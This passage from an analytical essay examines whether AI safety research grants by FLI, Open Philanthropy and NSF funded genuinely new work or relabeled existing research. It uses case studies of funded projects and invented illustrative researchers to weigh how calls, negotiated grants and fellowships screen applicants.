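The small budgets may also have affected who stayed in the competition. Money came up when Open Philanthropy spoke with several applicants who were considering withdrawing, though none of them did. Some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the long proposals and small grants had contributed, and that their loss might partly explain why the funded projects included relatively little on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. It never got to ask the applicants who left. If it was right, the small budgets drove away some researchers who could easily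 get money elsewhere, perhaps including some who would have relabeled their work. Budgets would have been less of a problem for researchers whose work was inexpensive or already mostly funded by other grants.

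## How much of the work funded in 2015 would have been done anyway?

Researchers would probably have done some of the work without FLI's money, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The best available judgments come from Open Philanthropy and, taken at face value, are consistent with nine to 28 of the 37 projects going ahead without the call.

### Open Philanthropy's two reviews

In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere. It didn't treat this as a major concern because it was far from clear that most of them would have, and because it also wanted the call as a whole to succeed. Talented applicants who lost because the money ran out might feel discouraged from working on AI safety later.

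This reservation was about other funders, which is a separate issue from relabeling. NSF might have funded a project that was new to the researcher and sincerely about safety. Marta might find no other funder and still keep proving theorems about warehouse robots with her current students.

Open Philanthropy published its second review in April 2017, about eighteen months into the projects. By then it was "somewhat more concerned" about relabeled proposals, which it contrasted with attempts "to identify or solve open problems in AI control or reliability". Its concern was therefore both that the work would have been done anyway and that it had little relevance to AI safety. Only the first part would apply to a researcher who kept working on a reliability problem that also mattered for advanced AI.

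Open Philanthropy did not explain why it had changed its mind. It may have drawn the lesson from the grantees' progress reports. But by 2017 it also had its own program officer for AI risks and may have been thinking of other proposals, so its concern may not be mainly about the 37 projects. Open Philanthropy did not regret the grant. Howie Lempel, its main contact for the call, believed the benefits of taking part had been worth the money, though he was less confident that they had been worth his time.

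### What the second review covers

The second review sorts most of the projects into groups. For some of them, but not all, Open Philanthropy gave an opinion on whether the work would have happened anyway.

| Group | Projects | Would they have happened without the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No opinion |
| Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
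| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and organizations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
| CFAR and SPARC | 2 | No opinion |
| Not described | 8 | No opinion |

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning skills and runs SPARC, a summer program for gifted high school students. Open Philanthropy had made separate grants to both by the time of the review, so they could at least find another funder later.

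The last row assumes that the groups do not overlap. But people in effective altruism may have run some of the policy projects, and in that case Open Philanthropy left more than eight projects undescribed.

The range of nine to 28 comes from this table. If the groups do not overlap and every judgment is right, nine projects would not have happened without the call, so at most 28 would have. The eight in effective altruism and at least one of the policy projects would have happened anyway, so the minimum is nine. But Open Philanthropy said only what was likely, and it had relatively low confidence in its judgments, so the true number could fall outside the range.

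The table provides little evidence about relabeling. Open Philanthropy's explicit judgments that work would have happened anyway were about the policy projects and people in effective altruism, who mostly had no need to relabel anything. A computer scientist with an established research program has more opportunity to relabel, but Open Philanthropy did not tie its concern to specific projects. It mostly avoided naming projects so that it could give rough impressions without causing "unwarranted reputational or other damage". This was fair to the researchers, but outsiders can't tell whether the concern was about two projects or twelve.

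### Open Philanthropy's own contribution

Open Philanthropy also tried to work out which projects its own money had made possible. In 2015 it thought FLI was very unlikely to have funded the additional proposals without its contribution, but by 2017 it was less sure. About eight of the 37 projects had been "below the bar" when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, but FLI might have funded some of them anyway by shrinking other grants. According to their first-year reports, six of these eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

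Open Philanthropy may also have influenced the selection. Dario Amodei, one of its advisers, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed they would probably have dropped out without his support.

These figures concern whether FLI would have funded a project without Open Philanthropy's help, not whether the researcher would have done the work without FLI. Suppose Marta's relabeled proposal had been just below the bar for funding. Open Philanthropy's money would have gotten her the grant, but she would have proved the same theorems without it. Her first-year report would probably also have been excellent, because she had half finished the work before she applied.

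### Five projects

FLI published abstracts of the projects it funded, so anyone can compare them with the researchers' other work. The five projects below show different degrees of continuity with that work and are not a representative sample. No known source accuses any of these researchers of relabeling.

**Stefano Ermon** of Stanford proposed better methods for reasoning about uncertainty. A self-driving car may have to estimate the probability that a pedestrian will cross the road, which can require adding up the weights of many possible situations. With 100 yes-or-no variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10³⁰. Exact methods are too slow for large problems, and most faster approximations come without guarantees of accuracy. In the abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, Ermon promised methods that would be fast enough for large problems and provide "certificates"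 of accuracy.

He had been working on this problem for at least two years. In *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality*, Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2013) had already objected that variational methods, a popular family of fast approximations, give no guarantee of quality. They instead imposed random parity constraints. Each constraint picks some of the variables at random and requires an even (or odd) number of them to be "yes", which rules out about half of the situations. A computer then looks for the heaviest situation that remains. If it repeatedly finds one of weight w or more after ten constraints, there are probably about 2¹⁰ situations at least that heavy. By repeating the search for every number of constraints, it can estimate the total to within a factor of 16 with high probability, provided it can solve each search problem. NSF grants supported the research.

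In *Tight Variational Bounds via Random Projections and I-Projections* (October 2015), Hsu, Achim and Ermon combined the same kind of random constraints with a variational method. They proved that the result has the guarantee such methods usually lack, as long as the computer finds the best possible approximation at each step. They presented this as an advance in probabilistic inference. FLI lists the paper among the results of its grants, but most of the projects were only due to start by September 2015, so the team had probably done much of the research before the money arrived.

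The research also continued for years. *Towards Efficient Discrete Integration via Adaptive Quantile Queries* (2019) cites papers from 2013, 2014 and 2019 by Ermon and various colleagues on closely related methods. It also cites 2006 work on similar constraints by his three co-authors on the 2013 paper. Ermon's proposal therefore kept the problem and main method of his earlier research. NSF had supported that research, so the proposal was also a plausible candidate for conventional funding, which counted against a proposal under FLI's own rule of thumb.

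But the papers don't show what Ermon would have done without the grant. He had moved from Cornell to Stanford since 2013, and a researcher at a new university may depend heavily on early grants. Bart Selman, one of his co-authors in 2013, shared his research background but responded to the call quite differently. Selman won an FLI grant with a proposal to use the theory of how much computation problems require to predict whether, and how quickly, AI could go from human to superhuman ability.

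**André Platzer** of Carnegie Mellon, who works in Marta's field, was open about continuing his research. He studies cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical motion, as in cars and aircraft. His abstract, which the Future of Life Institute published with its grant announcement, proposed to advance KeYmaera, a verification tool he had already developed. He had used it to analyze ACAS X, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. The analysis took considerable effort, which was worthwhile for a system with worldwide impact but might not be for an ordinary one. Platzer wanted to make verification of AI-based systems easy enough for wider use.

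Platzer would very probably have kept developing KeYmaera without the FLI grant. It is less clear whether he would have worked on AI-based systems as much or as soon, though he already described ACAS X as "AI-intensive". In January 2016, his group presented a paper on producing proofs that other software can check independently. Conferences usually select papers months in advance, so this work was probably also under way when the grant began. Reviewers funded the project even though they could see from the abstract that it built on an existing program.

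Alex Aiken, a computer scientist at Stanford, received $100,813 for "Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*. He pointed out that a coding mistake in a program that learns may only make it work less well, so testing can easily miss the error. He proposed to write several standard inference algorithms with computer-checked proofs that they obey the laws of probability.

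Two years later, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) published work close to this proposal in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*. They acknowledged an FLI grant by number without naming its holder, and Percy Liang had his own FLI grant, so the paper may not come from Aiken's project. Their method relies on a proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. In a small example, a programmer needs the slope of log(1 + eˣ) and mistakenly writes 1/(1 + eˣ). When she tries to prove her program correct, the proof assistant leaves her with the equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). She cannot prove it, but its right-hand side is the correct slope.

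Selsam and colleagues applied the method to an algorithm for training machine learning models. They proved that the adjustments it computes are correct on average and used it to train a small model on images of handwritten digits. Each pass through the data took only 7 percent longer than with TensorFlow, a standard software library. They acknowledged that their approach would be familiar to people who verify software, but called proving such properties of large programs that use randomness "a new goal". Applying an old method to a new goal is closer to reorientation than putting a new title on an old project would be. But researchers also set new goals without safety grants, so this work might have been done anyway.

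Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University gave the clearest public statement that his project was new. He said AI researchers began with "known knowns", such as chess, where a program knows everything about its world. In the 1980s they turned to "known unknowns", for which a program can calculate probabilities. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, he said its grant "will launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'", meaning things the designers had not anticipated.

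Dietterich's technical abstract describes a new purpose for existing tools. One was conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, provided that new data resemble the old. He wanted to add anomaly detection so that a system could detect when new data were different. He also wanted systems that learn from rewards to rule out unsafe outcomes before pursuing the reward. He cited his team's "deep experience" in machine learning, probabilistic modeling and planning. In 2016, he and three colleagues published a theoretical paper on detecting rare patterns. It fits the proposal, but it might also have fitted one about fraud or faulty sensors.

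Dietterich had already won the grant when FLI published his statement, so he had less reason to exaggerate than an applicant would. Francesca Rossi, another grantee, said in the same announcement that the program filled a gap in international funding. If so, some of the projects would have struggled to find money elsewhere. But both statements appeared in a press release by their new funder, before most of the work had begun. They are evidence of what the two grantees intended and believed, and no such evidence exists for most of the projects.

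Paul Christiano's proposal would be hard to mistake for a standard project in robustness or verification. It started from the problem that human control becomes more limiting and expensive as AI becomes more capable. He wanted to study systems that act as a human operator would have wanted if involved, without asking a person to approve every decision. Such a system could cause harm if it predicted the operator wrongly. The operator would also need some way to oversee decisions in areas too complex for a person to understand unaided.

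Christiano presented the project as an attempt to solve these problems, not to extend an existing tool. It is hard to see what other purpose he could have relabeled as AI safety. But his abstract doesn't show that he needed FLI's money to do the work. Someone whose main interest is AI safety may be quite likely to pursue such a project anyway, as Open Philanthropy thought the grantees in effective altruism were. So the project least likely to have been relabeled can still be one that would have been done without the grant.

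### What continuity can prove

Continuity with earlier work can show that a researcher was already studying the problem, using the method, or both. It is weaker evidence of what the researcher would have done without a grant, because people who change direction usually keep their methods.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a project would have happened anyway, then finds that it resembles the applicant's earlier papers. If 95 percent of projects that would have happened anyway show such a resemblance, and 70 percent of the others do too, her estimate should rise only to 58 percent. Suppose instead she finds that the project keeps both the same problem and the same method as the earlier papers. If that is true of 80 percent of projects that would have happened anyway and 30 percent of the others, her estimate should rise from 50 to 73 percent. These numbers are invented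 and are not estimates for any of the five projects, but they show why a reviewer should look for more than familiar methods.

A grant can also pay for more of the work a researcher already does. If Marta proves eight theorems instead of five because she can afford another student, three of them are additional, even though none looks like a change of direction. Comparing paper topics would miss these three. It would also make a new project look like a response to the money even if the researcher had planned it long before the call and would have started it without FLI.

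These comparisons cannot show whether the researchers were sincere. Ermon may have thought for years that guarantees would make autonomous systems safer but had no reason to say so in a paper about inference. A call for safety research would then have given him a reason to explain a motive he already had.

### Papers, workshops and the field

*Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2016, counts 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees and 87 workshops that they "organized and/or participated in". The grants funded 15 of the workshops. In most other cases, grantees attended or spoke at events held by others.

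The count of papers is probably slightly too high. The Future of Life Institute's website lists 43 publications, including two technical reports and a working paper, which do not normally go through peer review. One of the technical reports, perhaps listed by mistake, dates from 2013, more than a year before the call, so the grant cannot have paid for it. A larger problem is that even a perfect count would not measure how much of the work would have been done anyway, since a researcher who relabels a half-finished project will also publish papers, probably sooner than one who starts a new project.

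Open Philanthropy defended the 2015 round differently, arguing that drawing in researchers from neighboring fields was itself a goal. In its second review, it described its grant as primarily aimed at helping the AI safety field grow. It believed the call had prompted AI researchers in adjacent fields to consider what they might do about safety, and had made the subject seem more legitimate.

There is some evidence that the grants brought researchers from older fields into contact with people who worked on alignment. In June 2016, Dietterich and Liang helped organize a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at a leading machine learning conference. Their fellow organizers included two people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit. The participants discussed how to make systems robust to deliberate attacks and how to guarantee that a learning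 system will obey a formal specification. According to a report on the Future of Life Institute's website, "a research community is coalescing nicely around these questions". Open Philanthropy also thought the workshop had been good for the field, though one of the organizers, Jacob Steinhardt, was among Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

Two months earlier, MIRI had held a smaller workshop on formal verification and systems that reason about themselves. Daniel Selsam attended, about a year before he published his work on machine learning software. So did Ramana Kumar, who had an FLI grant to build simple models of programs that reason about modifying themselves, the problem Marta might have switched to. Kumar wrote in his abstract that he hoped to interest other people who work with proof assistants. Someone from an older field might pick up a new problem at a meeting like this, but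 the attendance list is not enough to tell whether anyone did.

Some of the wider effects are more speculative. Open Philanthropy thought that interest in the call might be related to a DARPA program on explainable AI, but had no specific information about a causal connection. It was uncertain how much the field had benefited overall, and thought its own money had probably added relatively little to that benefit, because FLI would have issued grants without it.

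Field building is a reasonable goal, but funders can use it to justify almost any grant. If a funder counts a grant as a success whenever the researcher comes to a workshop, even a grant that changed nothing else will count. FLI also had to reject most applicants, so funding somebody who would have done the same work anyway may have meant rejecting a newcomer who would have changed direction. And a funder could have invited Marta to a workshop for much less than a three-year grant costs, although she might have taken the invitation less seriously.

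A better test would be whether researchers from neighboring fields kept working on safety after their grants ended. Open Philanthropy's second review came too early to check this, since many of the projects still had more than a year to run.

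## Can a funder learn a researcher's real intentions before paying?

Before paying, a funder can learn a good deal about how a researcher thinks, but it cannot confirm what the researcher would do without the money. If the funder chooses a researcher and negotiates instead of issuing an open call, it has months to ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with the researcher's past work. A reviewer with a 300-word summary cannot do this. The best-documented example in AI safety is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford.

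### The grant to Percy Liang

According to *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*, Open Philanthropy gave Liang $25,000 in March 2017 so that he could spend significant time helping it decide whether to make a much larger grant. It asked him which problems he planned to work on, why he found them important and how he might make progress. Two of its technical advisers reviewed his answers. In May, a month after publishing its concern about relabeled proposals, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,337,600 over four years. Liang planned to spend about 20 percent of his research time on the work, and the grant would also support about three graduate students, according to *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*.

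Open Philanthropy wanted to train younger researchers, make technical progress and establish AI safety as a field. It did not describe any of these as a test for relabeling, so we can only infer how well they would work as one.

The grant came to about $334,000 a year, more than five times the average for FLI's 2015 projects. That was enough for Liang to take on students for the work without attaching it to another grant. In October 2017, two Berkeley professors, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, received $1,450,016 on similar terms. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes a four-year project involving four students and about 20 percent of each professor's time, with freedom to change focus.

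Liang planned to start with some of four topics: robustness to deliberate attacks, verification of machine learning software, systems that recognize their own uncertainty, and the use of language to tell a system its goals. The first two belong to older fields, and Liang co-wrote the 2017 paper with Selsam on proving machine learning software correct. But he had also held an FLI grant and helped organize the 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning. By 2017 some of his research was already safety research, so continuing it would not have been relabeling.

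### What each step can reveal

The planning grant cost less than 2 percent as much as the main grant and let Open Philanthropy see how Liang responded to its questions. Such a grant is most useful to a sincere newcomer, who needs time to work out a new problem and would otherwise do so unpaid. But it could also pay someone to relabel an old project. If Marta received $25,000 for a few months of discussion, she could find out which of her planned theorems interested the funder and then describe her existing work much more convincingly.

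A written account of why a problem matters is harder to fake than a title. Marta would have to explain what a proof about a warehouse robot has to do with far more capable systems, and a vague answer would count against her. Writing the account takes a few days. A clever scientist can still make a good, even correct, argument for work she would do anyway. Open Philanthropy asked Liang about problems, reasons and methods, but it does not report asking what he would do without the grant.

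Expert advisers might recognize an old project under a new title, but their time is scarce and they may disagree. Both of Liang's reviewers were largely positive and recommended the grant, although they disagreed with him, and with each other, about the value of some parts of the proposal. When experts disagree about what is relevant, a relabeled project is more likely to find a supporter. Advisers reading a research plan also mainly judge whether the work is good and useful, so they learn little about the researcher's motives.

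The size of a negotiated grant may do more to discourage relabeling than the advisers do. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that Marta has a 50 percent chance of winning $1,337,600 once talks begin, and that switching to self-modifying programs would cost her $28,000 more than relabeling. Under the earlier model, she should switch if advisers would catch more than about 4 percent of relabeled projects. But Open Philanthropy was looking for top researchers, who often have many students and projects that a switch would disrupt. If switching cost Marta $300,000 instead of $30,000, advisers would have to catch more than about 45 percent of relabeled projects before she should switch.

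Open Philanthropy planned to check in with Liang after paying, about every six months, or roughly eight times over the grant, with shorter conversations perhaps once a month. It wanted to know how the research was going, whether his team had new perspectives or priorities, and how else it could help. The meetings take up staff and research time, but they can reveal that a project has stalled or drifted. Like FLI's annual reviews, they might not expose Marta, because she would have honest progress to report every time.

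A researcher who commits 20 percent of her time to a grant could meet that commitment by counting whichever fifth of her research suits the grant best. A funder can more easily check what her students work on, because it can see what their theses are about. But another grant might have paid for the same student to write the same thesis.

Renewal depended on the advisers' evaluation of Liang's work, his proposed next steps, and how well his program brought students into the field. By the time of a renewal, the funder has several years of evidence but has already spent the money. A relabeler with good papers and successful students might pass this review easily. Open Philanthropy thought that if it did not renew, the most likely reason would be that Liang had decided alignment research was not a good fit for him or his students. That depends on the researcher saying so, which someone who had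 relabeled a project would be unlikely to do.

Open Philanthropy later gave Liang more money, recommending $1.5 million over three years. The recommendation probably came in November 2021, judging by a subsequent grant description copied on Longterm Wiki. The public announcement mentions the 2017 grant but does not evaluate it, so outsiders don't know what persuaded Open Philanthropy to continue.

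### Trust in shared aims

Open Philanthropy also publicly recorded that it disagreed with Liang about which problems and approaches were most important. It decided not to settle the disagreements before paying, because they rested largely on intuition and it could easily imagine coming to agree with him. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant, had already changed his mind once, after Liang defended a line of research that Dewey doubted. Open Philanthropy therefore left the agenda relatively open and planned to keep discussing it with Liang, its advisers and other researchers. It was "highly confident" that Liang understood and shared its interests and values.

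If that confidence was justified, the decision was sensible. A researcher who shares the funder's aims and knows the field better will probably choose better problems than the funder could write into an agreement. A fixed agenda would also do little to stop relabeling, since Marta could fill it with her existing plans.

But an open agenda makes misplaced trust harder to discover. If Marta promised to study self-modifying programs and returned to controllers after a year, her funder would notice. Under an open agenda, the same move would look like an honest change of mind. The funder then depends heavily on its judgment of her character. Open Philanthropy did not publish its evidence about Liang's character, though some of it was already public. He had helped organize the 2016 workshop before the negotiations began, and earlier actions are usually better evidence than statements made during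 a negotiation. But he already had FLI's money at the time, so the workshop doesn't show what he would have done without funding.

The disagreements are also ambiguous evidence. Someone who only wanted the money would have found it easier to agree with the funder. But a researcher who wants to keep an existing topic has a reason to argue that it is important. Marta might convince Dewey, perhaps correctly, that controllers matter more than self-modifying programs.

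Shared aims also don't guarantee that a grant will fund additional work, as the 2015 grants to people in effective altruism suggest. A funder that selects for sincerity may get less relabeling but more work that would have happened anyway. Funding the three students partly addresses this problem, because even a committed professor cannot hire people without money. If no one else would have paid them to do the work, three students over four years would provide up to twelve years of additional work.

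### Paying students instead of projects

A student starting a doctorate has few papers and no half-finished proof tool, and so has less work to relabel. The first research problem a student chooses may also shape their career. Open Philanthropy and FLI have both funded doctorates for reasons like these, under almost opposite rules.

Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship was open to students interested in "any research topic within AI", according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). Fellows had a broad mandate to consider which research was most likely to be valuable. In 2018, Open Philanthropy chose the first class of seven students from more than 180 applicants. One had created the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker, and another wanted to make machine learning provably reliable and fair. Between 2018 and 2022, the program selected 40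 students in five classes, at an estimated cost of $8.7 million.

The Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships support only research on "AI existential safety", meaning the prevention of catastrophes that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, for example by causing extinction. The institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* counts verification work only to the extent that it helps people analyze whether a system could cause such a catastrophe in new situations. It also lists some related work that does not automatically qualify.

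| | Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship | FLI's Buterin PhD fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible research | Any topic in AI | Work that could reduce existential risk from AI |
| Evidence of purpose | Interest in the long-term effects of AI | An explanation of how the proposed research would reduce the risk |
| Applicants who already have funding | Welcome | Must explain why it does not allow them to do this work |
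| Role of supervisors | May write letters of recommendation | Must confirm that they will support the student's safety research |

The AI Fellowship accepted any project in AI, so applicants did not need to relabel their work. They could still exaggerate their interest in the long-term effects of AI, which reviewers would find harder to check than a project's topic. The program also did not try to establish additionality. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Bergal (2021) invited students who already had funding to apply if the program's mission and community appealed to them.

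In its 2025 call, FLI asked about additionality directly, which it had not done in 2015. Current doctoral students had to explain why no existing funding allowed them to work on existential safety, according to a copy of the call in Granted AI's *FLI AI Safety Grants*. Whether a student's current grant permits a new topic is partly a matter of fact, so a false answer would be more serious than a generous description of relevance. But a student could truthfully say that no one else would pay for safety research and then spend the fellowship on something close to her supervisor's usual work.

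FLI probably meant its supervisor requirement to protect students from such pressure. According to *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, every supervisor, including any new one, had to confirm support for the student's safety research. First-year students, who may not yet have a permanent supervisor, needed only one willing professor. Mentors of postdoctoral researchers had to commit in writing, a rule that Harvard FAS's *Future of Life Institute* also lists.

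However, a professor can give a confirmation with almost no effort and gain a student whose tuition and $40,000 stipend someone else pays. Marta could sincerely promise to support a student's work on safety while suggesting controllers as a suitable subject. FLI's main later check was an annual progress report of about one page, much less than the regular conversations planned with Liang.

One of FLI's newer conditions requires fellows to agree to donate half of their gross pay to charity if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing, even on a safety team. FLI says the purpose is to keep the research community free of financial conflicts of interest. The condition might also deter people who want a funded doctorate followed by a well-paid industry job. But it would deter sincere applicants who think they could do the most good on a company's safety team, so it selects partly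 for agreement with FLI's view of those companies.

The difference in rules may have mattered less than who made the choices. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* lists eleven fellows. Five of them also held Buterin fellowships, and the two funders split the cost equally. FLI is not accepting fellowship applications in fall 2026 while it reassesses the program's direction, though it has not said that relabeling was a reason.

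### Favoritism, inexperience and cost

Negotiated grants usually begin with an invitation, so a good researcher the funder doesn't know may never get to compete. Selecting for shared values can make this worse. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave scholarships to two students as part of an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". Someone who has spent years in the funder's social circle can easily sound value-aligned, and a relabeler can learn the same vocabulary. Open competitions such as the AI Fellowship reduce the problem but don't remove it. When a funder publishes its reservations about a grant, as Open Philanthropy did with the Liang grant, outsiders can at least question its reasoning.

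Advisers' interests can also narrow what a funder sees. Open Philanthropy drew its example topics for the fellowship partly from technical advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford. It acknowledged that the papers it listed overrepresented deep learning and researchers its staff had talked to, and it encouraged applicants to propose other topics. A researcher whom its advisers misjudge may have few other large funders to turn to. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay from 2026, points out that Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder.

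In 2025, critics also objected that people who make AI safety grants have little grantmaking experience outside effective altruism and rely too much on informal judgment. They wanted funders to hire from established foundations and score applications against written criteria. Some of these critics had been denied grants, so they had firsthand knowledge of the process but also a motive to criticize it. Scores would make favoritism easier to spot, but relabelers could tailor their applications to published criteria. Criteria based on facts, such as what an applicant's students work on, would be harder to exploit than criteria based on stated aims.

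Experienced grantmakers from other fields could work with technical advisers, though they would still depend on the advisers to recognize a relabeled project. Another option is to train new grantmakers. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) describes work on an AI safety grantmaking course for the training organization BlueDot. If the course's teachers all come from the same community, it may add grantmakers without making their judgment more varied.

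Staff time may limit negotiated grants more than any of these objections. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work, though it had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance. $1 billion of that would pay for about 750 grants the size of Liang's, which would require about 1,500 in-depth check-ins a year.

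In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited anyone to send a 300-word expression of interest, after which staff would ask strong applicants for a full proposal. The funder told some applicants to "revise and resubmit" and kept the form open for three more months so that they could try again. A second attempt helps newcomers whose ideas are better than their first drafts, but it also gives relabelers another chance to word their existing research to fit the call.

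## Can the wording of a call keep relabeled work out?

The wording of a call can keep out some relabeled projects, mainly when the funder requires content that an old project lacks. It does little to keep out researchers whose existing work already has the right form, and it cannot show what they would do without the grant. The best example is a program that NSF launched in 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

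NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) was a call for research on systems with machine learning components, with a planned budget of $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. Applicants could ask for up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. NSF reviewed the proposals and chose the winners, while its partners could only observe and read documents such as anonymous reviews. Open Philanthropy could not question applicants at length, as it had with Percy Liang, so screening depended on the call and NSF's reviewers.

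### What NSF ruled out

A scope clause is a sentence in a call that determines which work is eligible. One of NSF's clauses ruled out projects that apply existing machine learning methods without incorporating safety characteristics, such as robustness, uncertainty or the risk of rare disasters. A team that predicts which patients will return to hospital could not qualify just by pointing out that mistakes in hospitals are dangerous, but it could qualify by also measuring how uncertain each prediction is. If the team had always planned to do that, the clause would not have changed its work. NSF had a similar exclusion for projects that focus on learning systems but not on their safety.

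Another clause excluded proposals that improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. Suppose a team improves a program so that it recognizes 98 percent of road signs instead of 97. Cars that use the program will probably have fewer accidents, but this is ordinary performance research, which car companies already have good reason to pay for. Almost any technical improvement makes some product a little safer, so without this clause much machine learning research could have qualified under a new title.

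However, the by-product clause excludes only projects whose safety benefits come from fixing incompetence that standard tests measure. A project might help a model recognize its situation, or give developers an inspection tool that they would mostly use to make models more capable. Neither project aims to raise scores on standard tests, so both could pass even if they advanced capabilities more than safety.

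An applicant can also choose a less standard test. If the road-sign team measured accuracy in heavy snow, it could call the result robustness, although a generally better program would probably do better in snow too. Researchers can check afterwards whether accuracy in snow rises with overall accuracy, but reviewers of a proposal have no results to check. NSF excluded only work that increases safety "primarily" through general improvement, so reviewers had to decide how much of the safety gain could come from it.

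The last exclusion in NSF's call was research on securing learning systems against adversaries. The call doesn't explain this exclusion, but the reason may be that other agencies already funded such research. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) contrasts NSF's clause with GARD, a DARPA program that supported defenses against attacks on AI systems. If NSF wanted to avoid duplicating that work, the clause probably increased additionality. It also excluded an obvious group of potential relabelers, since many robustness researchers study deliberate attacks.

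### The compulsory sections

NSF required every proposal to contain four sections with fixed headings, and it returned without review any proposal that lacked one.

- **Components:** which parts of the system learn, and why they suit it.
- **Rationale:** what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, in plain language, and why that matters.
- **Safety Plan:** what the applicants assume about the system's environment, and an at least partly automated technique for establishing how far the system is safe under those assumptions.
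- **Validation:** how the applicants would test the technique through simulation, prototypes and integration with a real system, possibly a scaled-down one. For grants above $800,000, they had to experiment on a real system.

NSF staff can check the headings quickly, but only an expert can judge the content under them. NSF therefore added the content of each section to its usual review criteria. In FLI's 2015 call, an applicant could pass the first stage with a short argument that the project mattered. NSF's applicants had up to 15 pages and had to define safety and specify how they would test for it.

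Ines, another invented example, studies robustness. She trains programs to recognize road signs even when an attacker has changed each pixel of the picture slightly, up to a set limit. She trains each program on the changes that cause the largest errors, to make the average of those errors as small as possible. She would like NSF to fund the next three years of this work.

| NSF's requirement | Ines's existing project | What she would have to change |
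|---|---|---|
| Safety characteristics | Passes, because NSF names robustness | Nothing |
| More than a by-product of standard performance | Passes, because her training does not aim at accuracy on ordinary pictures | Nothing |
| No defense against adversaries | Fails | Her wording, or the changes she trains on |
| Components | Passes | Nothing, beyond describing the program |
| Rationale | Fails, because it covers single pictures and not a whole vehicle | Work out how misread pictures affect braking |
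| Safety Plan | Passes in part | State the speeds, weather and lighting she assumes |
| Validation | Fails, because she tests only on stored pictures | Use a simulator and a small vehicle |

Ines could get around the adversary clause by replacing "attacker" with "worst-case disturbance". The formula stays the same, because δ can stand for a hostile change or for dirt on the lens. An alert reviewer might object that dirt does not form the most confusing pattern of pixels. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report on a later NSF workshop, similarly notes that researchers often restrict attacks on vision systems to small mathematical changes, while practical disturbances come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. If the reviewer insisted, Ines would have to train on fog and glare, which would be a modest change of direction.

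The Rationale is harder to satisfy just by rewording a proposal. Suppose Ines's program misses a stop sign in 1 percent of pictures, and a car takes 20 pictures as it approaches. If the misses were independent and one correct reading were enough to make the car brake, the chance of missing the sign in all 20 would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if all the misses come from signs covered in mud, the program will miss a muddy sign 20 times in a row, and the car will fail to stop at 1 percent of signs. Ines has never needed to know which is true, because her papers report errors per picture, but she would have to find out before making a serious claim about the whole vehicle.

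She could still promise this analysis and put little effort into it. But the promise would be specific enough for NSF to ask about it in her annual reports, which NSF also planned to share with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

In the earlier model of Marta's choice, compulsory sections add work to relabeling, but also to switching, because a newcomer has to write the same sections. They therefore favor switching only if a new project would fit the format more easily than the old one.

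Marta's original proposal would fail because she wrote her robot's controller by hand and has no learning component to describe. But her mixed proposal, in which one student studies a neural network as the controller, could pass. NSF's headings closely follow the standard form of a verification theorem, and she already has the other parts: an assumption about the sensor, a safety property, a half-finished proof tool and a robot to test. The headings would require Ines to do new work, while Marta would only need to add a part to work she had already planned.

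### What NSF funded

NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in its first round, an average of about $990,000 each. That is more than six times FLI's average ordinary research grant in 2015. In the earlier model, Marta would prefer to switch for a grant of about this size even if reviewers caught only a small share of relabeled proposals.

NSF published a summary of each project, usually one or two sentences long. At least six of the 11 projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. Princeton researchers planned a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes when necessary, and a team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned stress tests for power systems. Three projects are about learning methods more generally, including one at Wisconsin on detecting data unlike anything a system has encountered before. Only two concern AI that generates text or other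 sequences, one at Harvard and one at UCLA with Illinois.

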